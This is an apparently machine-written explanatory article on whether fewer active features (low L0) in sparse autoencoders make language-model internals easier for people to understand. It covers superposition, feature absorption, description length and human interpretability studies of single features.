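# Does a small number of active features make a neural network easier for people to understand?

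## What is being counted, and what counts as understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of this research now studies language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use. Nobody can read such a list directly, so researchers try to rewrite it as a sum of a few meaningful parts. They often assume that people will understand a description better if it has fewer parts. Whether they are right depends on which parts they count and what task they give the reader.

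### Features and superposition

Neurons, the individual numbers in the list, make poor units, though they are the natural parts to start from. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual alternative is the feature, a learned direction in the space of activations. Each feature is a particular pattern across many neurons and can be active or inactive on an input. Some papers say "latent" instead. A concept is the human-readable meaning that a feature may or may not have. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Elhage,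 Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, do not define features by whether humans understand them, because a protein-folding program like AlphaFold might well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described.

The leading explanation for why one neuron would respond to both HTTP requests and Korean is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so their directions have to overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are each represented by an arrow of length 1, drawn from the same point and 120 degrees apart. Each colour's reading is how far the activation reaches along its arrow, with negative readings treated as zero. If only red is present, red reads 1 and the other two read −½, which becomes zero, so the answer is correct. If red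 and green are both present, each reads ½, which gives the right colours at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, so the scheme works only when few colours appear at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. They gave a network five synthetic concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

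Superposition is still a hypothesis for full-size language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation from a few active features drawn from a large set. Its encoder takes the activation h and assigns each feature a strength, giving a list z that is mostly zeros. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

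‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of all the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher picks. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k.

L0 is the average number of an SAE's features that are active on one token at one place in the model, so a lower L0 means more sparsity. Dictionary size is the total number of features in the SAE. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) used an early SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a public SAE for the older model GPT-2, with a dictionary size of 25,000 and an L0 of 65. About a quarter of one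 per cent of its features are active on a typical token.

An SAE with a lower L0 usually needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues combine both in one measure, description length, which is the number of bits needed to state which features are active and how strongly. It is at most about L0 × (B + log₂ D), where B is the number of bits for one strength and D is the dictionary size. With B at 7, the GPT-2 SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for the model's 768 raw numbers at the same precision. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. If a dictionary had a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, L0 would fall to 1, the lowest it can go, but identifying the active entry would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, apparently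 because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, but on either figure the sparsest description is longer than the SAE's.

Features describe what is present at one point in the model. A circuit is a set of model parts and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. For example, a language model will tend to continue the text A B C A B with C. Barez and colleagues describe how a two-layer model does this. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) copies each token's identity onto the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the second B, a head in the next layer attends to the position with that trace and makes C more likely as the next token.

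An attribution graph is a diagram for one prompt that shows which active features influenced which others and the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the model's layers compute instead of rebuilding a single activation.

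### Two arguments for sparsity

An activation can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways, and reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer any of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how sparsity helps choose among them. Suppose two concepts almost never occur together. Along the concepts' own directions, an example containing one of them needs one nonzero number. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs two. Requiring few active features therefore picks out the original directions, provided the concepts are sparse in the data. This argument would hold even if only another program ever looked at the features. It also doesn't justify making the number of active features as low as possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a sparse autoencoder mixes correlated concepts together when its L0, the average number of features active per input,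 is too low.

The other argument is that the reader has fewer things to look at. Ameisen and colleagues call sparsity key to their method because it lets them concentrate on a small set of features out of tens of millions. They acknowledge that this assumes only active features matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why these features were inactive, but a graph of active features leaves them out.

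The reader's argument also depends on being able to interpret features one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. If 65 active features have this property, a reader can interpret each one separately. If any two of them might interact, the reader also has 2,080 pairs to consider, far more than working memory can hold. So some of the benefit people credit to a low count may come from independence. Elhage and colleagues rank this kind of decomposability as the most important property a representation can have, above any property related to the number of active features.

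Either argument can hold without the other. The dictionary with one entry per text gives the reader a single item but recovers no reusable concept. An SAE could recover every concept perfectly and still leave thousands of them active on a page of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separate the recovery of structure from whether a feature's description is good, whether an explanation is faithful, and whether the features are useful for a task. They argue that these outcomes can agree, but that the definitions don't guarantee it. So finding cleaner features at some L0 does not by itself show that people can read them more easily.

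### Why L0 stands in for a reader

It is hard to train a network directly to be understandable to people. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network in tiny steps and needs a score that changes smoothly with each one. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that interpretability ratings, whether from people or language models, don't provide such a score and are often too slow to collect. L0, by contrast, takes almost no computation.

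L0 is hard to train on directly because a small change in a feature's strength rarely changes how many strengths are nonzero, which leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow. The standard loss instead penalises the sum of the strengths, which also shrinks features that are plainly present. A standard SAE is therefore trained on a substitute for L0, which is itself a substitute for a person's judgement of interpretability. Researchers sometimes use that judgement to choose a target L0. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, aimed for the low hundreds after a preliminary look at which values gave interpretable results in their own interface.

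### Counts that get conflated

"Sparse" can describe any of the following, and a low value of one does not imply a low value of another.

| Count | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Features active on one token at one place | 65 in the GPT-2 SAE |
| Dictionary size | Features available, active or not | 25,000 in the same SAE |
| Nodes and edges | Parts and connections in a circuit or graph | Often hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, even after pruning |
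| Items shown | What a reader actually has on the screen | The labelled boxes in a simplified "DAG" diagram |
| Nonzero weights | Connections inside the model that are not zero | Few in a model trained to have sparse weights |

An SAE's L0 counts the active features for a single token at a single layer, so the total for a whole prompt is much larger. If each of 26 layers has an SAE with an L0 of 50, a 20-token prompt produces 50 × 26 × 20 = 26,000 active features. At ten seconds each, a reader would need about 72 hours to look at them all.

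Comparisons between papers can go wrong for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues report an average L0 of 88 for their largest transcoder on an 18-layer research model, and 235 for the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both look denser than an L0 of 50, but they appear to cover all layers at once, so 20 tokens would give roughly 1,800 and 4,700 active features, far fewer than the 26,000.

Even that is too much to read, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They published the graph for one acronym prompt at four sizes. Completeness, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.83 with 137, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. All four graphs used features from the same transcoder, so L0 did not cause the drop.

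Grouping features shortens the display further. On the "DAG" prompt, three separate features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one box because only the initial D mattered there. Such a box resembles what psychologists call a chunk, several items that a person has learned to treat as one unit in memory. But the researcher drew the box, and a newcomer may have to look at all three features inside it. Ameisen and colleagues tested their boxes by suppressing the features inside and watching the output. They deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams often leave out dull but necessary parts.

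Sparsity can also mean having few nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues describe methods that constrain a model's weights during training so that few connections remain. This leaves fewer connections to trace, but many units may still be active on a given prompt.

### What counts as understanding

Researchers measure understanding with several tasks, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest is recognition, in which someone sees a few texts that activated a feature and picks out which new text will activate it. Naming is harder because the person has to put the concept into words. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat any such description as a hypothesis, to be tested on near misses where the feature should stay inactive. "Words for countries" might fit every example shown and still be wrong if the feature stays inactive for countries outside North America. A language model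 can also take the test by using the description to predict when the feature is active. The quality of its predictions is the automated interpretability score.

Predicting the model's output concerns the whole system. Researchers call this simulation, but they also use that word for predicting a feature's activity from an explanation. Barez and colleagues would score output prediction as the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it. The subtraction is important because people can often guess what a language model will write from the prompt alone.

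Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had used 9 + 9 to get the last digit. A reader who generalized from this would expect suppressing the features for the 9 to give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

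Catching errors is the task closest to the work of an overseer, who must decide whether to accept, correct or stop what a model does. Barez and colleagues propose showing people faulty outputs, with and without an explanation, and asking what caused the fault. They would record how accurate the answers are, how long people take, and how many errors they fix.

Finally, researchers can ask people to rate their own understanding. This is easy to do, but Barez and colleagues don't include it among the human tests they recommend. A rating records how well people feel they understand, so a short, tidy diagram could raise it just by looking manageable, even if the reader predicts nothing better than before. The survey raises a closely related concern about current practice, which is that researchers reward explanations for being persuasive when they check how understandable an explanation is but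 neglect its faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

For a lower count to help an overseer, then, all of the following have to be true:

1. At the lower L0, each feature still corresponds to one concept that the model uses.
2. A person can tell what that concept is from the evidence on the screen.
3. The lower L0 leaves fewer items to read once one has added up all the tokens and layers and pruned the result.
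4. The reader can keep those items in mind together, or take them singly without missing an interaction that matters.
5. The shortened explanation is still faithful, so that neither the pruned features nor the inactive ones were driving the behaviour.
6. The overseer predicts the model or catches its mistakes more often with the short explanation than with a longer one, or with none.

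## What lowering the count does to the features themselves

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. The error rises as L0 falls, but the plot doesn't show changes in the features themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that below a certain L0, training blends the missing concepts into the features that remain, so the reader has fewer features to look at but each one is harder to read.

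### How a low L0 mixes concepts

The paper's smallest example has two concepts whose directions are at right angles. Each concept has a strength of 1 whenever it is present. The first is present alone on 40% of inputs, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The SAE has two features but can use only one on each input.

Suppose each feature matches one concept. When the first concept is alone, the reconstruction is perfect. When both are present, the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

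Suppose the first feature instead points along 0.6 × (first concept) + 0.4 × (second concept), rescaled to length 1. When the first concept is alone, the error rises from 0 to 0.308, because the reconstruction now includes some of the absent second concept. When both are present, the error falls from 1 to 0.077, because a single feature now covers most of both. The average error is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154, well under half that of the correct features. Training reduces the error, so it moves the features away from the correct ones.

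Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a version of this for any number of concepts. If a feature is sometimes active while the limit on L0 excludes another concept that is present, tilting the feature toward the missing concept by a small amount ε changes the average error by about −2εPM. P is how often this situation occurs, and M is the average product of the two concepts' strengths when it does. Both are positive, so a small enough tilt always lowers the error, and even an SAE that started with perfect features would drift away from them.

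Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five synthetic concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two are present on average. They call this average the true L0. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five concepts. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The features for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept but none of each other. When the first concept was negatively correlated with the other four, their features picked up a negative amount of it instead.

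In a language model, this could mean that a feature for French poetry has a small negative component for Harry Potter, because the two seldom appear together. Someone reading the texts that activate the feature would probably never notice. The mixture would matter more to someone who tests an explanation by strengthening the feature and watching the output, because that would also push the model away from Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures are part of the reason steering models with SAE features often works poorly.

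The proof predicts positive mixing whenever two concepts occur together, but in the experiment the mixing followed the sign of the correlation and vanished when the correlation was zero. This is probably because the proof leaves out the bias, a constant that real SAEs add to every reconstruction. A bias can supply the average amount of a missing concept, so that only deviations from that average mix into other features. In either case, an SAE trained on real text is very unlikely to avoid mixing, because so many concepts in language are correlated.

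A larger experiment had 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. When the SAE was trained with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of concepts, and the features for the most common concepts were among the worst. This SAE had an error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand with all 50 correct directions, and at the same L0 its error was 4.88. Someone choosing between the two on the usual plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the SAE with the correct directions.

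### How a high L0 mixes them too

At an L0 of 18, the SAE in the 50-concept experiment also learned mixtures, but for a different reason. It had enough active features to reconstruct every concept present, so blending concepts did not lower the error. But nothing prevented blending either, because with seven features to spare, many different sets of directions fit the activation equally well. Lowering L0 narrows that choice, but only until L0 reaches the number of concepts present.

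Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. Many features were still correct at an L0 of 18, but none were at 5. The damage from a high L0 was also easier to undo. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training at an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they began at 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong. These experiments suggest that a researcher who has to guess should guess high, rather than treat a lower count as the safer choice for readability.

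### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows how many concepts are present in a language model's activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without that number. If many features each contain a little of the same concept, they will point partly in the same direction or partly in opposite ones. The proposed measure is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of feature directions, ignoring minus signs. Cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 or −1 for directions along the same line. In the 50-concept experiment, this average was lowest at an L0 of 11, the correct value.

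They then trained SAEs with a dictionary of 32,768 features on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, at a range of L0s. In both models, the average similarity jumped once L0 fell below about 200. They also used sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a labelled property of a text from only a few of the SAE's features. Performance across more than 100 of these tasks peaked at an L0 of around 200.

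If this is right, many SAEs in use are too sparse. Most of the public ones that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up had an L0 below 100, and the range that Barez and colleagues describe as common for top-k SAEs, 32 to 150, is also below 200. But 200 may not be right for every model, and even for Gemma it is a rough estimate. On one layer, the average similarity had a long flat stretch with no clear lowest point, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on the bend just before the jump. On another layer, the best value was about 200 for one type of SAE and 250 to 300 for another. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially those that are too low. It also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a whole series of SAEs. An attempt to adjust L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but took a lot of tuning on language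 models.

There may also be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some features looked cleaner than at 200 while others looked worse, which suggests that 750 was too low for some features and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 features for the 50 synthetic concepts, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, and the features were still somewhat mixed even then. An SAE for a language model probably always has fewer features than the model has concepts.

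In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a harder synthetic test with 16,384 concepts, some of them correlated and many arranged in hierarchies, with 34 present on average. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features at L0s from 15 to 45, and none recovered the concepts properly at any L0. The best reached an F1 of about 0.88, where F1 is a score that combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 when there are neither. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. A higher L0 led to fewer misses but more false alarms. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, Shi, Li and colleagues note that the L0 at which an SAE's directions best match the true ones differs from the L0 at which its features are active at the right times. So even when the true concepts are known, the best L0 depends on what the features are for.

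Synthetic data may be easier or harder for SAEs than data from a real model. The test's designers built it on the assumption that every concept is a straight direction, and they acknowledge that they don't know how many concepts, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic. But SAEs also rely on concepts being straight directions, so failure here is hard to blame on the data.

The other evidence for an L0 of 200 comes from sparse probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how reliable that method is. The large set of tasks used for the Gemma and Llama results was the most reliable benchmark in the audit, and it gave nearly the same score when repeated on the same SAE. But it was unreliable at ranking SAEs that differed only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and when the classifiers could use 16 features,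 a different variant scored highest in each round. Some of the Gemma results use that 16-feature version. They are good evidence that an L0 of 10 is worse than 200, but they can't show whether 150 is worse than 200.

A good probing score is also weak evidence that the features are right. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests, including one form of sparse probing. Probing also doesn't test whether a person can understand the features. A classifier can get the right answer by adding up sixteen muddled features, which a person can't easily do.

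### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The problems so far come from an L0 that is too low for the number of concepts. Hierarchical concepts cause another problem, because an SAE can use fewer active features by dropping the general concept.

The milder form is feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE becomes two or more narrower features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track the first letter of a token. In a public SAE for Gemma with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this a problem in itself, since a person can easily identify both features, and whether one or two is better depends on the purpose. But L0 can mislead here, because the reader has two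 labels to learn where one might have been enough, while L0 is no higher because a token never activates both.

Splitting and feature absorption were both more frequent in SAEs with a lower L0. Absorption is the more serious problem. For example, in another Gemma SAE, with an L0 of 59, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

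Chanin and colleagues checked that the "short" feature had replaced the main "starts with S" feature for that word. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's did, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Suppressing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction and repeated the test, the effect was no longer significant. The model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but a reader would have to look for it in the feature labeled "short" instead of the one labeled "starts with S".

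Absorption happens because it lowers L0 without making the reconstruction worse. When the SAE has learned the correct features, two are active for "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. If the SAE adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature, it can leave the general "starts with S" feature inactive and use only one. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second concept occurred only together with the first, the SAE's feature for the first was inactive whenever the second was present.

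The two-concept example from earlier has the same structure, since the second concept there never occurs alone. Tilting one feature reduced the error from 0.4 to 0.154, but keeping the first feature correct and making the second an equal blend of both concepts reduces it to zero, because each input then needs only one feature. This SAE is perfect by the training objective, though its second feature doesn't correspond to either concept.

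Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that this is unavoidable in an idealised version of SAE training. In an optimal solution, no feature is active only when another feature is active. A feature for "short" would break that rule if the SAE also had a complete feature for "starts with S". *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that hierarchies create absorbed solutions in which training can settle. The lack of a complete "starts with S" feature in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the language model lacks the concept. Real SAEs satisfied Dorrell's conditions on the dataset they were trained on, but violated them more as the test data became less similar to it.

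Absorption is particularly misleading because people usually interpret a feature by looking at texts on which it is active. Here those texts do contain words that start with S. The description is wrong only about tokens on which the feature is inactive, and people don't see those. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern across many SAEs. At a low L0, first-letter features gave few false alarms but missed many cases, and at a high L0 the reverse was true. So in a very sparse SAE, an active feature is fairly good evidence that what it describes is present, but it can't be relied on to be active whenever that thing is present. That would be a serious weakness in a feature for deception, since an overseer would want to take its inactivity as a sign that the model isn't being deceptive.

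Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, and there was more of it in SAEs with a lower L0 or a larger dictionary. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the measure counts a case only when the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. The measure also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma.

The cleanest first-letter features appeared at L0s of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma and 50 to 100 in the second half, which is hard to reconcile with an ideal L0 near 200. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal, because the results varied considerably between letters. The SAEs were also of a different type from most of those behind the figure of 200. But part of the gap may come from how the features were tested. The first-letter test scores one feature per letter, while probing can combine as many as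 16, so a concept spread over several features will do badly on the first test but may do well on the second. Reading features one at a time is closer to the first-letter test, so the best L0 for a human reader could be lower than the best L0 for a classifier. Nobody has established this, but it is a reason to check the figure of 200 before applying it to human readers.

### Counting bits instead of features

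Splitting, absorption and the dictionary with one entry per text all lower L0 by making the dictionary more specialised, a drawback that L0 doesn't measure. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing SAEs by description length instead. Their upper bound on it, L0 × (B + log₂ D), rises with the dictionary size D as well as with L0.

In the GPT-2 example, recording a feature's strength takes 7 bits, and identifying it among 25,000 features takes about 14.6. The 65 active features therefore need 455 bits for their strengths and 950 for their identities, so about two thirds of the description is used to identify features. With one entry per text, nearly all of the description is used this way, with 7 bits for the strength and 1,999 for the identity. That corrected total of 2,006 bits is 43% longer than the SAE's description but much shorter than the raw activation, so the example is a weaker case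 against extreme sparsity than it appeared to be with the printed total of 13,993.

The bound treats all features as equally likely. If one knows how often each feature is active, common patterns can have shorter codes. Stating whether a feature is active then takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where p is the fraction of inputs on which it is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to decide when splitting is worthwhile. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 20% of inputs. An SAE could have one feature for each and use both when both are present. Or it could have three features, for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", of which at most one is ever active. Both versions reconstruct the activation equally well.

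| A and B occur together on | L0 with two features | L0 with three | Bits with two features | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of inputs (independent) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| 18% of inputs | 0.40 | 0.22 | 1.44 | 0.96 |

With two features, the description length is 2 × H(0.20) = 1.44 bits in both rows. Adding a third feature lowers L0 in both rows, but when the concepts are independent it lengthens the description to 2 × H(0.16) + H(0.04) = 1.51 bits. When A and B nearly always occur together, it shortens the description to 2 × H(0.02) + H(0.18) = 0.96 bits. The third feature shortens the description only if the concepts occur together on more than about 9% of inputs, roughly twice as often as chance would produce, but it lowers L0 if they ever occur together.

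This result depends on coding each feature separately. A code that took the relations between features into account would need the same number of bits for both versions, because they carry the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify separate coding by independent additivity, the requirement that people can understand features one at a time. The argument against unnecessary splitting therefore depends on this assumption about readers, not on compression itself.

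The same assumption makes description length a poor way to prevent absorption. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. An SAE with features for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" has an L0 of 0.20 and needs H(0.05) + H(0.15) = 0.90 bits. An SAE with a complete "animal" feature and a "bird" feature has an L0 of 0.25 and needs H(0.05) + H(0.20) = 1.01 bits. Both measures are lower for the absorbed version, in which the "animal" feature does not activate on birds. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a hierarchical code that specifies whether there is a bird only when there is an animal. This reduces the complete version to 0.88 bits, slightly less than the absorbed one. But it requires a different kind of SAE, whose features form trees.

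They tried the approach on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with various L0s and dictionary sizes, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and looked at a random sample of features from each kind. With a high L0 and a small dictionary, the features looked like dots and small fragments. With a low L0 and a large dictionary, they looked like whole digits, close to particular images in the collection. The SAE with the shortest description fell between the two, and its features resembled pen strokes that several digits could share.

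Here a lower L0 clearly produced memorised examples instead of reusable parts, but this is weaker evidence about what people understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the strokes more meaningful based on their own inspection. Their view is understandable, because strokes show how a 7 and a 1 are alike. But most people would probably be better at naming a single feature if it showed a whole 7 rather than a slanted line.

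The method also can't be used to choose an L0 for an SAE whose dictionary size is already fixed, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out. It compares SAEs that have the same reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed dictionary size changes that error.

A more basic objection is that bits don't measure human effort. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 features adds only one bit per active feature, or 65 bits per token, but it gives a person 25,000 more features to learn. The calculation leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, because it is sent only once for a huge dataset. But a person who examines only ten prompts may spend most of the time working out what the features mean. The formula also assigns the same 14.6 bits to identifying a feature for Canada as to identifying one that nobody can put into words. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that description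 length could reduce the need for human ratings, which they describe as subjective and expensive. But they didn't test any readers, so their results can't show that people find shorter descriptions easier to understand.

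## Whether people can tell what a single feature responds to

How well people seem to understand a feature depends on the task they are given. Most tests of how well people understand single features use one of these four tasks.

| Task | What the person sees | What the person does | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Five texts, four of which activate the feature | Picks the one that does not | 20% |
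| Two images | Images that activate the feature, images that do not, and two new ones | Picks the new image that activates it | 50% |
| Pointing | Images that activate the feature, heatmaps of where it is active, and a new image | Clicks where the feature is active | 50 out of 100 |
| Naming | The same examples and heatmaps | Writes a short description | Depends on the scoring |

All of them measure whether people can recognise a concept from examples. None requires people to think about several features at once.

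### Picking out the intruder

The intruder task is older than SAEs. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues used it on topic models, programs that find groups of related words in a collection of documents. They added an out-of-place word to the words of one topic and asked people to find it. If people can find the intruder, the other words must have something in common that people recognise. In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues used the same test on SPINE, a method that represents each word by a list of numbers, most of them zero.

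Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the task to SAE features. The usual tests start from a written description, so a clear feature can score poorly if its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose instead count a feature as interpretable if a person can separate texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if they can't describe the difference.

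On each trial, the judge saw five passages of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature, and the fifth activated only other features. Paulo and Belrose highlighted the active tokens in the first four and a similar number of random tokens in the fifth, so that the judge couldn't find it just by looking for the passage without highlights.

Two researchers who study SAE features did the intruder task themselves, on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They picked the intruder 64% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Each feature had only 10 to 20 trials, so a single feature's score could easily be off by 12 points, but the average is far above chance. People new to SAE features might score lower.

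Accuracy also depended on how strongly the feature was active. The four activating passages in each trial came from the same tenth of the feature's range of strengths, and accuracy rose to 78% when that was the strongest tenth. Weak activations seem to be harder partly because they often have a different meaning from strong ones. In a version of the test given only to a language model, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different tenth than the other four. The model found a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, which would be very unlikely if the feature were simply on or off and had one meaning throughout.

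This suggests one way a lower L0 could help readers. In a top-k SAE, a smaller k should remove many weak activations, which could raise people's average score even if the strong activations meant the same as before. But every SAE in the human test had a k of 32, so the results can't show whether this happens. Paulo and Belrose also tried their method on public SAEs with other levels of sparsity, but only automated judges scored those.

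### Choosing between two images

The larger human studies use image models. In the most common design, a person sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely activate it, then decides which of two new images also activates it strongly. Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced this design for individual neurons.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used this design to compare neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They chose 80 neurons from each classifier and collected the 300 images that activated each neuron most. For each neuron, they then used non-negative matrix factorization to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images. Like an SAE, this method rewrites activations as sums of learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers in the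 directions or their strengths. They tested the direction that was most often the most active of the ten.

The researchers recruited 481 people and collected 16,835 responses. Each person judged either neurons or learned directions. They analysed the results of 392 people, excluding those who failed the practice trials or attention checks or took an unusual amount of time.

In the first experiment, people could sometimes succeed without understanding the feature. For example, if the images that barely activate it all show monkeys, a person can rule out a new image of a monkey without knowing what the feature responds to. The other two experiments therefore used contrasting images from the same categories as the activating ones, or from closely related categories.

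| Experiment | Model | Contrasting images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did significantly better with learned directions in every comparison, and on ResNet50 the gap nearly doubled once the categories matched. The percentage of correct answers understates the difference, because people who see no pattern still guess right half the time. If they guess whenever they don't recognise the pattern, 76.2% correct means they recognised it on 52% of trials, and 85.1% means 70%. The learned directions also affected the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the better scores can't be explained by the directions being clear but unimportant.

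Even so, this is evidence for replacing neurons with learned directions, not for lowering L0. Colin and colleagues always learned ten directions and never varied how many were active, so the advantage could come entirely from each direction matching one visual pattern. The nearest comparison for language models, in *Towards monosemanticity*, has the same limitation. A single author rated 162 neurons and features and found the features much easier to interpret.

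The image study measured a different kind of sparsity, which is how many neurons a direction draws on. On a scale where 1 means a single neuron, ResNet50's directions averaged 0.40 and VGG16's averaged 0.45. ResNet50's directions were spread over more neurons, but people understood them better, with 85.1% correct against 81.5% for VGG16's. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the results do show that a direction does not have to be sparse in this sense for people to recognise it.

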